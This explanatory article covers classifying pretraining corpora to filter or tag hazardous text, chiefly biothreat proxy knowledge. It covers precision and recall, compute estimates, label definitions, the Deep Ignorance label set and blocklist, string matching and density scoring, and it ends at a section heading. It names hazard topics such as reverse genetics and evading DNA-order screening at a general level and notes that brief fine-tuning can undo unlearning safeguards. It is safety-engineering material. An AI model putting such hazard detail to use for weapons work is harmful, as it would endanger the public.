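# Classifying trillions of tokens for filtering or conditional pretraining: cost and accuracy

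## What it means to score a pretraining corpus

A pretraining corpus is the text a large language model learns from during pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of its training. Scoring a corpus means running a filter or classifier over every document in it and recording the result. Each score describes one property of a document, such as how likely it is to contain hazardous biology or how toxic its language is. The target content is the kind of text the developer wants to find. The developer can use the scores to decide which documents the model will learn from, and how.

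In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe the model as producing a probability distribution over the next piece of text, given the pieces before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the piece that actually came next gets a higher probability. The model learns grammar, facts and habits of speech from the same text, without anyone selecting lessons or marking what is important, so a corpus that includes papers on dangerous viruses will also teach it some virology.

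Most of that text comes from the web. Some companies run their own crawlers, but many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public collection of website snapshots that has been growing since 2007. The raw snapshots contain a lot of boilerplate, gibberish and repetition, and developers discard much of it before they look for anything hazardous.

### Tokens, documents and segments

A model predicts text in pieces called tokens, which are typically words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. Different tokenizers split the same page differently, so token counts from two sources are only roughly comparable. Penedo and colleagues use the tokenizer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) recounts several public corpora with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 so that their sizes can be compared.

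A document is one item in the corpus, usually the main text of a single web page. The *FineWeb Datasheet* shows a complete record from FineWeb, a large English web corpus built by the company Hugging Face. The text is a 69-token comment on a peanut butter and jam crème brûlée. The record also includes the web address, the crawl date and a language score of 0.948729, which is a classifier's estimate that the text is English. This document has therefore already been scored once, and FineWeb's builders kept only pages with an English score of at least 0.65. A score for hazardous biology would be another field in the same record.

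A segment is a stretch of a document that a classifier processes on its own, such as a sentence, a paragraph or a fixed-length block. Segments are useful because many classifiers can process only a limited number of tokens at once, and the harmful part of a page may be only a few lines long.

Segments differ from the windows on which a model trains. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small, fully documented model whose training documents were joined end to end, with a separator token between them, and then cut into windows of 4,096 tokens. One window can hold half a dozen ordinary web pages or a fraction of a long report. Document scores are easiest to compute before the documents are joined, while each still has its own boundaries and address.

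Because documents vary in length, a claim that a filter "removed 1% of the data" means little unless it specifies documents or tokens. FineWeb's documents average 695 tokens in the count by Oepen and colleagues, while the English scientific articles in *SciLaD* (2025), a corpus of research papers, average about 6,000. If a biology filter flags 1% of the documents in a web corpus, and the flagged documents are all 6,000-token articles while the rest average 700 tokens, the filter has flagged about 8% of the tokens.

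Current open corpora run to tens of trillions of tokens. FineWeb had 15 trillion when Penedo and colleagues released it in 2024, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) puts it at more than 18.5 trillion. Oepen and colleagues count 24 billion documents and 17 trillion tokens in one intermediate version. Essential AI's corpus, *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), has 24 trillion tokens in 23.6 billion documents, or about 1,000 tokens each. A person who judged one of those documents every second, without a break, would need roughly 750 years. Misjudging one document in a thousand would produce more than 23 million errors.

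Scoring at this scale is nonetheless routine. FineWeb had about 36 trillion tokens after basic filters, 20 trillion after removing duplicates within each snapshot, and 15 trillion after further quality filters. Essential AI labeled every document in its corpus for topic, page type, complexity and quality. A score can also come from a document's web address alone. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) processed all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual sister corpus this way, but could assign a region to only about a quarter of them.

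Storing each document's score, and not just the decision, is useful because a developer can then change the threshold (the score above which a document is flagged) without running the classifier again.

### Three uses of a score

The simplest use of a document's score is to decide whether to remove the document from the corpus. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used scores this way to keep text related to biological threats out of a model's training data. Removing a document also removes any harmless text it contains. It shrinks the corpus too, so a developer who wants to train on the same number of tokens must find replacement text or repeat some of what remains.

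A developer can instead leave the document in place and mask the flagged tokens from the loss, the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce. The model still reads those tokens as context for what follows, but its errors in predicting them do not count, so it does not learn to produce them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compare this loss masking with a stricter version that also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder. Plain masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but they point out that a model that still reads the flagged tokens may form some internal representation of their meaning. The placeholder prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

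The third use is to tag the text for conditional pretraining. The developer inserts a control token, a special token that marks a property of the text after it, such as good or bad, and then trains on everything. The model learns both kinds of text and the tag that goes with each, so whoever runs the finished model can supply the "good" tag to ask for that kind of output. Unlike removal, tagging leaves the undesired material in what the model has learned, so it is better suited to controlling how a model behaves than to keeping it ignorant of something.

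The same classification error has different consequences depending on whether a developer filters the corpus or tags it for conditional pretraining. If the classifier misses a toxic page, a developer who filters trains on it as ordinary text, while one who tags trains on it as an example of good text. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless page, filtering removes the page, while tagging keeps it with a misleading label.

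### Why the decision comes before training

All three uses change training, so the developer has to choose one before it starts. Pretraining often ends with annealing, a short phase on text selected for higher quality, and that text must also be scored.

There is no practical way to remove a document from a model after training. Each document makes small adjustments to parameters that billions of other tokens also adjust, so no part of the finished model corresponds to that document alone. Machine unlearning methods try to suppress knowledge after training, but the results are fragile. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind. Rathi and Radford, citing the literature, also describe capabilities that already exist in a base model as extremely hard to remove.

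Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is cheaper than retraining it, but refusal leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's plain-language account of its paper, gives the example of a model that does not know how to make a bomb, which is unlikely to help someone make one even if it never refuses.

Wrongly removing text is therefore easier to repair than wrongly keeping it. The developer can later train the model further on useful text that the filter removed. But if the filter lets target content through, the only dependable correction is to fix the filter and train again from the beginning, or from a copy of the model saved before it was trained on that content. This is a good reason to measure a filter's errors before training.

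### Counting right and wrong decisions

Every document either is target content or is not, and the filter either flags it or does not. The resulting table of four counts is the confusion matrix. Here is one for an invented sample of 10,000 documents whose true status is known:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Target content | 800 (true positives) | 200 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
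| Harmless | 450 (false positives) | 8,550 (true negatives) | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

Five figures follow from it:

- Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of all documents that really are target content: 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%.
- Recall is the share of the target content that the filter flags: 800 out of 1,000, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are target content: 800 out of 1,250, or 64%.
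- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the filter flags: 450 out of 9,000, or 5%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it is 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 ÷ 1.44, or about 0.71.

Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on how many harmless documents the filter flags by mistake, but precision is measured over all flagged documents and the false-positive rate over all harmless ones. In the example, the filter flags only 5% of harmless documents, yet 36% of its flags are wrong because there are nine harmless documents for every target one. Precision falls further as target content gets rarer and that ratio grows.

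Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide for the same reason. This filter has an accuracy of 93.5%, but a filter that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 90% and a recall of zero.

The F1 score avoids that problem by ignoring true negatives, and it is convenient for comparing two classifiers on the same test set. But it weights precision and recall equally, which may not match a developer's priorities. Someone trying to keep weapons-related biology out of a model, for example, may accept many false positives to catch a little more of it. Precision also depends on prevalence, so an F1 score from a test set in which half the documents are target content will not hold for a corpus in which almost none are.

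Lowering the threshold flags more documents. This raises recall or leaves it unchanged, raises the false-positive rate, and usually lowers precision. A precision or recall figure therefore describes a classifier only at one threshold.

On a real corpus, the developer knows only the bottom row of the table, which gives the numbers of documents flagged and not flagged. Estimating the other rows requires someone to judge the true status of a sample of documents.

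### Two rules for compute

The unit for both training and scoring costs is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Write N for the number of parameters in a model and D for the number of tokens it processes. Two approximations then cover most of what a planner needs:

- Reading text with a model costs about 2 × N × D FLOP.
- Training a model on text costs about 6 × N × D FLOP.

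Both factors appear in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and recent work such as *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses them. The 2 comes from the forward pass, the calculation from input to output, in which each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so the total for training is 2 + 4 = 6.

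The rules leave out the computation needed to relate each token to the others in the same input, which grows with the length of the input. For a transformer of standard proportions, the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives this extra computation, as a fraction of the rules' estimate, as the input length divided by 12 times the model's width (the number of values with which it represents each token). A model of width 4,096 reading 4,096 tokens at a time needs about 8% more computation, which is safe to ignore in a rough estimate. A small classifier of width 1,024 reading 8,192 tokens at a time needs about two-thirds more, so the 2 × N × D rule can understate the computation needed to run small models over long documents.

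Papers also differ in how they count the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. The 2020 paper leaves it out of N, while *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) includes the embedding matrices in a more detailed count. The choice matters most for small models, where the table can be a large share of the parameters.

For example, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion, or 6 × 10²² FLOP. If a filtering mistake forces the developer to start over, they must repeat that computation. Running a classifier with 300 million parameters over the same corpus once takes 2 × 300 million × 1 trillion, or 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 1% of the training compute. O'Brien and colleagues report a figure of the same order, under 1%, for their own filtering.

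Classifying text takes less compute than training on it because classification needs only the forward pass, which is about a third of training's compute per parameter and token. The classifier can also be far smaller than the model being trained, since recognizing a kind of text takes much less capacity than learning to produce all kinds.

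## Defining the target and getting labelled examples

"Hazardous biology" is too vague to score documents with. Two virologists could label the same papers differently, and a classifier trained on both sets of labels would learn their inconsistencies. The target content therefore needs a written definition that a person or language model can apply even to pages its writer didn't anticipate. Mistakes in the definition are hard to notice later because the test labels follow it as well as the training labels. A classifier built on a poor definition can still get a high F1 score.

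### From a vague aim to a written definition

One way to start is with a threat model, an account of how someone could cause the harm and where a language model might help them. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used threat models to write a public test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. For biology, they divided the making of a weapon into planning, design, building, testing and release, then chose topics for these stages. Planning includes the history of bioweapons and published research on making pathogens more transmissible or virulent. Building includes reverse genetics, the reconstruction of viruses in a laboratory, and ways around the screening of DNA orders.

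They also sorted knowledge into three hazard levels. Green covers general biology, yellow covers expert topics such as reverse genetics, and red covers direct instructions, such as a "cookbook" for smallpox. A public dataset of red material would help attackers, so the benchmark uses yellow topics that are precursors, neighbors or components of red ones as a proxy. O'Brien and colleagues adopted this target for *Deep Ignorance* and call it biothreat proxy knowledge. They filtered it out on the assumption that a model without the yellow knowledge will also lack the red. This is more plausible for components than for neighbors, since a model can miss one topic and still learn the one next to it.

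A list of topics leaves many documents undecided, because most topics contain both dangerous and ordinary material. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, a test of which biology questions chatbots refuse, divide the field into three sets with a policy for each:

- Catastrophe Avoidance covers a very small set of topics, such as protocols for obtaining live high-risk pathogens. Developers should exclude this material from training data.
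- Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) covers material such as detailed virus engineering methods. Models with controlled access can offer it to legitimate scientists.
- Related Biology covers everything a model should always answer, including general or widely known facts about risky subjects.

Related Biology is especially useful to a labeler because 10 of its 24 themes are close to the boundary, in areas such as virology, biosafety and bioweapons. These themes provide examples of harmless text about dangerous subjects.

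Some real documents would probably get different labels under the two definitions. A popular history of anthrax attacks fits the WMDP topic of historical bioweapons, but it looks like Related Biology in *BioTIER*. A detailed protocol for reconstructing a virus is target content under WMDP, while *BioTIER* seems to place it among the material that approved scientists may use. A developer who wants to serve those scientists with a separate model has to keep the protocol in that model's corpus. Recording a tier for each labelled document, rather than just yes or no, lets the developer use the same labels for both models.

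Both documents are dual-use, meaning that the same text can help a vaccine researcher and an attacker. This makes definition the hardest step, because the labeler has to judge how much the text would add to an attacker's abilities, and reasonable experts differ on that. Rathi and Radford also describe classifier-based filtering as hard to get right for dual-use information. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) treats how precisely a developer can target harmful information as an open question.

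Defining the target by type of data removes some of this judgment. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. They assign specific types of data to each level according to how much they expect training on that type to add to a model's dangerous capabilities. A labeler can probably recognize a type of dataset more reliably than a level of danger. The scheme is designed for pathogen data, though, so it is less useful for labeling text such as forum posts.

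### Writing down what is harmless

A definition should list harmless content as well as harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's work on screening chatbot conversations, includes a definition for chemical weapons with both lists. The harmful list covers steps such as combining a chemical with a munition and getting around export controls. The harmless list covers ordinary chemistry, such as water purification, and everyday subjects, such as gardening. It also covers harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as ransomware, because the classifier was meant to detect only content about chemical weapons.

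In that work, training on examples generated from the harmless list improved robustness to attacks by over 40%. Leaving out any one of the three groups of harmless examples made the classifiers worse. The gain may be smaller for web pages than for conversations, but a document classifier also needs examples from both sides of the boundary.

However, examples very close to the boundary can add noise. The same team left out some supposedly benign examples from automated attacks for this reason, because they resembled the harmful categories too closely. Near misses help only if the definition makes clear how to label them. Expert text was difficult even with both lists. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in the much harder GPQA.

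These definitions can be very detailed. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), another safety classifier, has 29 policies for harmful content and 17 shared policies for harmless content, with 2,940 subcategories between them. Each harmful-content policy lists the legitimate uses that border on it, and each subcategory has a list of surface cues and links to harmless look-alikes. The violence policy has a boundary for figurative language that the policies for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons do not need. This boundary would cover a phrase like "this traffic is killing me".

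The definition for a corpus also has to apply to whole documents, so it should specify whether a passing mention counts, whether one hazardous paragraph is enough to flag a long report, and which label a borderline document gets. Under O'Brien and colleagues' instructions, a document was target content if it met any single criterion or was borderline.

Most definitions need revising once they are applied to real text, so it is worth testing one on a small sample first. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for removing dual-use knowledge from models, had a language model tag dual-use concepts, studied the results in batches of 100, and revised the instructions after each batch. The revisions added examples and a rule that a concept is not dual-use if merely seeking information about it may serve a harmful aim.

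### Sources of labels

Once the definition is stable, the developer needs labelled documents. Experts give the most trustworthy labels but are expensive. The WMDP questions cost more than $200,000 to develop, or about $48 each, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. Labelling a document takes less work than writing a question, but experts still cannot read enough pages to represent the web. Developers therefore often reuse documents that experts chose for another purpose.

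A developer can get labels more cheaply from a teacher model, a large language model that judges a sample of documents against the written definition. The developer then trains a small classifier on the teacher's answers. FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, used this method to label its sample. Rathi and Radford instead label individual tokens, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into recognizable features.

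A teacher model's mistakes are consistent, so the small classifier learns them as rules. The teacher's labels may also reflect a different definition of harm from the intended one. *Constitutional Classifiers* found that classifiers built from a chat model trained to be harmless performed worse than those built from the raw pretrained model. The paper suggests that the chat model's existing bias, such as treating all talk of explosives as harmful, conflicted with the paper's narrower definition. These experiments used the chat model as a starting point for classifiers, but a chat model used as a teacher could have the same bias.

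Developers who have no labeled text can use synthetic documents. Chen and colleagues had none for testing classifiers of text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they generated it. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training answer WMDP questions to produce harmful documents, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU as harmless ones.

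A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on this synthetic test set, with an F1 score of 0.96, ahead of a much smaller fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. The ranking did not hold on real pretraining data, where adding the prompted classifier as a second step after the fine-tuned one produced a filter that slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous questions instead of reducing it. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt. Either way, synthetic documents are a weak basis for choosing between classifiers whose scores are this close.

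Rewriting known examples is a compromise between real and synthetic text. A language model rewrites a hazardous paper as, say, a lecture, and the lecture gets the same label as the paper. This works only if the lecture keeps the content that made the paper hazardous.

### The *Deep Ignorance* label set

O'Brien and colleagues combined three of these sources: expert-chosen papers, rewrites and teacher judgments. They started from two collections that Li and colleagues had assembled from PubMed, an index of biomedical literature. One has 24,453 papers with proxy knowledge, including the papers behind the WMDP biology questions. The other has 66,360 papers on general biology. Li and colleagues excluded the proxy papers from the general collection, along with papers that matched certain keywords. These exclusions make the harmless labels more reliable, but they probably also remove many of the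 most instructive harmless papers, which use hazardous vocabulary for an ordinary purpose.

The main weakness, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, is that nearly all of these documents are scientific papers. The same knowledge can appear on the web in a news article, a lecture transcript or an exam, and a classifier trained only on papers might miss it. O'Brien's team made three additions to broaden the set.

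| Source | Proxy documents in training set | Harmless documents in training set | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Expert-labeled papers and texts, including other subjects | 15,231 | 59,041 | Harmless examples from other subjects: too little variety outside biology |
| Rewrites as lectures, exams and articles | 45,801 | 18,575 | Hazardous content appears in only one genre |
| Web documents judged by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 | Papers do not resemble the web text the filter will process |
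| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 | |

The training set has 198,184 documents in all, with about 30,000 more each for validation (adjusting the method) and testing.

A Llama model rewrote every proxy paper and a sample of the general ones as a lecture, an exam and an article. It was instructed to keep all technical terms, numbers and statistical findings in the lectures and articles. Each rewrite therefore repeats much of its source, so O'Brien and colleagues kept all versions of a paper in the same split. If a paper were in the training set and its lecture version in the test set, the classifier could score well by recognizing the paper, and the test would overstate its performance on new material.

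The texts from other subjects cover economics, physics, chemistry, law and offensive cybersecurity, and all are labeled harmless. Cybersecurity attacks are harmful in the ordinary sense, but they are not what a biology filter targets. Ransomware has the same role in Anthropic's chemistry definition.

The web documents made the label set more like the text that the classifier would score. O'Brien and colleagues took about 75,000 documents that their keyword blocklist had flagged in DCLM, the web corpus they trained on, and had Llama 3.3 70B label them, using instructions they had first tuned on the validation set. Llama labelled only about 11% of the documents as proxy knowledge, so this step mainly supplied harmless pages that contain suspicious words, which are the examples a classifier most needs in order to correct a blocklist.

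Llama was also instructed to lean toward flagging technical text about COVID. O'Brien and colleagues later found that nontechnical discussion of the pandemic was a common false positive among the text their filters removed. The instruction may have contributed, but the blocklist alone could have caused much of this. The published instructions omit the criteria themselves, a common precaution in this field, so outsiders cannot fully check the definition and the labels are harder to audit.

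A classifier could also gain accuracy on this mixture by learning to recognize Llama's writing style, because about 71% of the rewrites in the training set are proxy documents, compared with 11% of the web documents. A developer copying the design could rewrite equal numbers of documents from each class, and should measure errors separately for each source.

The paper also has two inconsistencies relevant to reproducing the set. The three splits contain 20,119 original proxy papers, not the 24,453 reported. The rewriting model is listed as Llama 3.1 8B in the data description but as Llama 3.3 70B in the appendix with the prompts.

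### Using clusters to save teacher calls

A random sample wastes many teacher calls on documents that are nearly alike. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFILTERING*, group similar documents first and let the teacher judge a sample from each group. Their aim was to select good-quality text, not to find hazards, but the method works with any label a teacher can give. It has four steps:

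1. An embedding model turns each document into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Documents over 2,048 tokens go through in chunks.
2. A clustering algorithm repeatedly merges each group with its nearest neighbor. Five rounds produce a tree with large, mixed clusters at the top and small, similar ones at the bottom.
3. Starting at the top, the teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores 100 random chunks from a cluster for quality from 0 to 5. The algorithm averages the scores and rescales the average to between 0 and 1.
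4. If the average falls below a lower limit, the algorithm discards the whole cluster. If it is above an upper limit, the algorithm keeps the whole cluster. Otherwise it moves down the tree and repeats the test on the smaller clusters inside.

The saving depends on how well the clusters separate good text from bad. If the algorithm finishes with K clusters and samples N chunks from each one it tests, it needs at most 2 × K × N teacher calls, however many documents the clusters contain. Busa-Fekete and colleagues checked the separation by measuring how mixed the teacher's scores were within each cluster. Clusters at every level of the tree were less mixed than a random sample of the corpus, and deeper clusters tended to be less mixed than those above them.

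With these settings, the teacher judged fewer than 10% of the chunks. The team then trained Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each, drawn from three public corpora. Averaged over eight benchmarks, models trained on the filtered text did 1–5% better in relative terms than models trained on unfiltered text. The method beat the FineWeb-Edu classifier at the two smaller sizes and matched it at the largest, but Busa-Fekete and colleagues call that comparison inconclusive because the two methods used different teachers.

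Their mathematical guarantee is much looser than the results might suggest. With probability 1 − δ, the average quality of the discarded text exceeds the lower limit by no more than √(ln(1.3K/δ)/N). For 1,000 final clusters (K), 100 samples per cluster (N) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that margin is about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their experiments used a less conservative statistical estimate.

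Rare hazards are harder to filter out than poor quality. Suppose 1% of the documents in a large cluster are hazardous. A sample of 100 will contain none of them about 37% of the time, and even if it contains one, the cluster's average will still look safe, so the algorithm would keep the whole cluster. The method also averages chunk scores over a long document, which could hide one dangerous section.

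Fewer than 10% of documents can still mean more than 500 million teacher calls, because the FineWeb version in these experiments had 5.85 billion documents. *Deep Ignorance* used about 75,000. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the clustering method labels the entire corpus, while *Deep Ignorance* only needed examples to train a classifier. A developer who only needs training examples could use the clusters to choose them, taking a few documents from each so that the sample includes unusual kinds of text.

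### Checks before training

Labeling errors are much cheaper to fix before anyone trains a classifier on them. The first thing to measure is whether two labelers, working independently from the same definition, agree. Raw agreement is misleading when the target is rare, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two labelers each flag 50 of 1,000 documents and agree on 950. That is 95% agreement, but chance would give 90.5%, so kappa is about 0.47. Both labelers flagged only 25 of the 75 documents that at least one of them flagged.

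In *ConceptGuard*, two graduate students independently checked about 1,000 of the tags, or 15%, and reached a kappa of 0.81. They could accept a tag, reject it or mark it "unclear". The "unclear" option is worth copying because those cases show where the definition needs another rule. The developer should also compare the teacher's labels with experts' labels, since two labelers can agree and both be wrong.

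Duplicates across splits are easier to fix. Web corpora often contain several copies of a page, which can end up in different splits. The safe approach is to group copies, near-copies and rewrites by source first, then assign each group to a single split.

The labels can also overlap, less obviously, with the test of the finished model. The proxy papers in *Deep Ignorance* include those on which the WMDP questions were based, and O'Brien and colleagues also used WMDP to measure what their models had learned. Their filter may therefore be better at removing the knowledge in that test than other equally dangerous knowledge. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining, acknowledges a related problem. The same classifier selected its training data and defined some of its evaluation data, so both may share blind spots. A set of documents labeled by people who had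 no part in building the filter is a good safeguard.

The developer should count the labeled examples of each class for every genre and language in the corpus. Where examples are missing, the classifier's behavior is unknown. The annealing data in *Deep Ignorance* included FLAN, a collection of instruction-and-answer examples with many translation tasks, but the classifier was trained only on English text. O'Brien and colleagues say these tasks may have caused false positives, including the removal of a text on drought monitoring.

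## Building a keyword blocklist

The cheapest filter to build from labeled examples is a blocklist, which flags any document containing enough of its listed words and phrases. A blocklist runs on ordinary processors, and anyone can look up which terms flagged a page. But it matches characters, not meaning, so it can't distinguish a virology protocol from a news story that uses the same words.

### Searching for thousands of terms in one pass

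*Efficient String Matching* (Aho and Corasick, 1975) describes a method that finds every term on a blocklist in a single pass through the text. Searching for each term separately would mean reading the corpus 6,000 times for a list of 6,000 terms. When Aho and Corasick used their method in a library search program, the program ran five to ten times faster.

The method first merges the terms into a tree in which terms with the same opening letters share a branch. In Aho and Corasick's example, the terms are "he", "she", "his" and "hers", and the three that start with "h" share a branch. Each point in the tree, called a state, represents the letters matched so far. The method then adds a fallback link from each state to the state for the longest ending of its letters that also begins a term. For example, the fallback link from "she" leads to "he".

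To search the word "ushers", the program reads one letter at a time:

1. No term begins with "u", so the program stays at the start.
2. The letters "s", "h" and "e" lead along the branch for "she". The program reports "she" and also "he", which ends at the same letter.
3. No term begins with "sher", so at "r" the program follows the fallback link to "he" and continues from there to "her".
4. The final "s" completes "hers".

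The program never rereads earlier text. It takes one ordinary step per character, and the fallback steps can't outnumber the ordinary ones, so a text of n characters takes fewer than 2n steps however many terms there are. Extra terms make the tree slower to build, but the program builds it only once. A list of 6,000 terms of 15 characters each needs at most about 90,000 states.

In practice, adding terms makes the tree take more memory and usually produces more matches to record. Speed also depends heavily on how the program stores the tree, according to *Engineering faster double-array Aho-Corasick automata* (Kanda, Akabe and Oda, 2022). The paper describes a layout that finds the next state with one addition and one comparison. With the paper's open-source library, a program that splits Japanese text into words ran 2.6 times as fast as with other implementations.

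The search is also easy to divide among processors, because no document's result depends on another's. For example, 15 trillion tokens at four characters each make about 60 terabytes of text. If each processor core scans 100 megabytes per second, 100 cores would finish in under two hours, not counting the time to read the files from storage. O'Brien and colleagues leave this kind of work out of their compute estimate because it takes so little compute compared with running a model.

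The search method finds "he" inside "ushers", so a program that should match only whole words must also check the characters on either side of each match. Before the search, the program should convert the terms and the text to the same form, with consistent capitalization, hyphens and special characters. This matters for biology, where authors may write a Greek letter or spell it out.

### The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist

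O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist from the 15,231 expert-chosen papers with proxy knowledge in their training set. They used Llama 3.3 70B to extract scientific terms from each paper that would rarely appear in other kinds of text. They instructed the model to include names of organisms, compounds and diseases, along with specialized methods, units and acronyms, and to exclude everyday English, general scientific vocabulary, and words that became common during the COVID-19 pandemic.

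Llama then classified each term again, without the paper, as relevant to biological risk or not. This second pass helps because a term can look hazardous in a paper about a dangerous virus but be routine elsewhere. The prompt instructed Llama to reject terms from unrelated biology, terms from outside biology, and terms common in general text. It also favored keeping terms, since a term had to meet only one of the hazard criteria.

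O'Brien and colleagues then applied a ratio test, comparing how often each term appeared in the proxy papers and in the general biology papers. They tried several cutoffs on their validation set and chose 0.4. They say this means that proxy papers account for at least 40% of each remaining term's occurrences. However, their formula divides a percentage of proxy papers by a number of general papers, which would not produce that result. Anyone reproducing the list should check the released code.

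If the 40% explanation is right, the test is fairly lenient. Proxy papers make up 27% of the two original collections, so a term would reach 40% if it were only about 1.8 times as common in proxy papers as in general ones.

The test also has two weaknesses. It compares proxy papers with other biology papers, not with the web, so a term that is rare in biology but common in news stories can pass. Li and colleagues also kept papers with certain keywords out of the general collection, so any of those keywords that became blocklist candidates would look more specific to hazardous papers than they are.

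The final list has 6,178 terms. A published sample of 100 includes terms for pathogens and the animals that carry them, genes and proteins, cell lines, immune responses, drugs, laboratory techniques and commercial test kits. Many of these terms are common in medical research, so a paper on cancer or vaccines could easily contain several.

For this reason, a document must contain at least two terms to be flagged, although one sentence in the paper gives the threshold as "more than two". The paper also doesn't specify whether one term used twice counts as two. These details can considerably change how many documents are flagged, so a developer should state them exactly.

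The paper is also inconsistent about where the terms came from. Its overview says they came from all 24,453 proxy papers, but its more detailed appendix says they came only from the training papers. If the overview were correct, the list would include terms taken from the test papers, and the test would overstate its recall.

### What the accuracy figures measure

O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on two sets, the first without the web documents that Llama labeled and the second with them. The paper does not report the false-positive rates in this table, but they follow from its other figures and the sizes of the test sets.

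| Test set | Recall | Precision | F1 score | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Without web documents | 98.02% | 58.28% | 0.73 | about 53% |
| With web documents | 98.21% | 44.02% | 0.61 | about 69% |

The recall is excellent for such a simple method, and it supports using the blocklist as a first filter for scientific papers. But it may not hold for the web. The web documents in the test came from a sample that the blocklist had already flagged, so the blocklist could not miss any of them. Accordingly, adding these 7,664 documents gives the blocklist 1,027 more true positives, about 6,637 more false positives and no more false negatives.

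The second test therefore gives no information about hazardous web pages that the blocklist misses. The fall in precision from 58% to 44% also depends on how many flagged web pages O'Brien and colleagues chose to add. Neither figure is the precision on the real corpus, which must be measured separately.

The false-positive rates on the test set are higher than they would be on ordinary web pages, because most of the harmless test documents are biology papers or pages chosen for containing suspicious words. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of pretraining documents, or about 35 million out of 410 million, and 9.36% of annealing documents. As long as the list does better than chance, its false-positive rate on the pretraining corpus can't be higher than 8.42%.

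O'Brien and colleagues removed all flagged documents in one version of their filter and, in others, sent them to a classifier for a second decision. Removing them all did little damage to general ability, with the resulting model averaging 55.5% on four general benchmarks, compared with 56.1% for a model trained on unfiltered data. They were surprised by how little the filtering affected unrelated knowledge, and concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That seems reasonable for the knowledge they measured, but an average over four benchmarks could easily hide the loss of a small subject or a minority dialect.

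### Counting terms or measuring density

A rule that counts blocklist terms flags long documents more often, even if they are no more hazardous per page, because they have more opportunities to match. Suppose harmless text on a medical subject contains a blocklist term about once every 2,000 tokens, at random. A 700-token page would have about a 5% chance of containing at least two terms, but a 6,000-token article would have about an 80% chance.

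C4, an English web corpus from 2019, seems to show this effect at scale. Its builders removed every document that contained any word from a list of offensive terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports the size of the corpus with and without this filter. The filter removed 30 million of 395 million documents (8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of pages that use offensive words, but a one-word rule would remove long documents more often in any case.

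Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compiled a list of named entities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and scored each document by the density of these names instead of their count. This reduces the penalty for length. A 700-token page with two matches has about the same density as a 6,000-token report with 17.

Density has the opposite weakness, because harmless text can dilute a hazardous passage. If the long report has ten matches, all in one dangerous section, it will score lower than the short page with two. A developer can avoid this by scoring each segment separately and keeping the highest score, though very short segments would then need a minimum number of matches.

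There is little evidence on how well density scoring works. It used the least compute of the methods Chen and colleagues tried, but they left it out of their F1 comparison because the list covered only some of the harms they wanted to find. They also tested it alongside their fine-tuned classifier, letting either one flag a document, but this did not consistently improve the tradeoff between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping useful science. They suggest the classifier was already catching much of the text that contained the names. Their result doesn't show how the list would perform alone or as a first step before a classifier.

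### Harmless text that contains the terms

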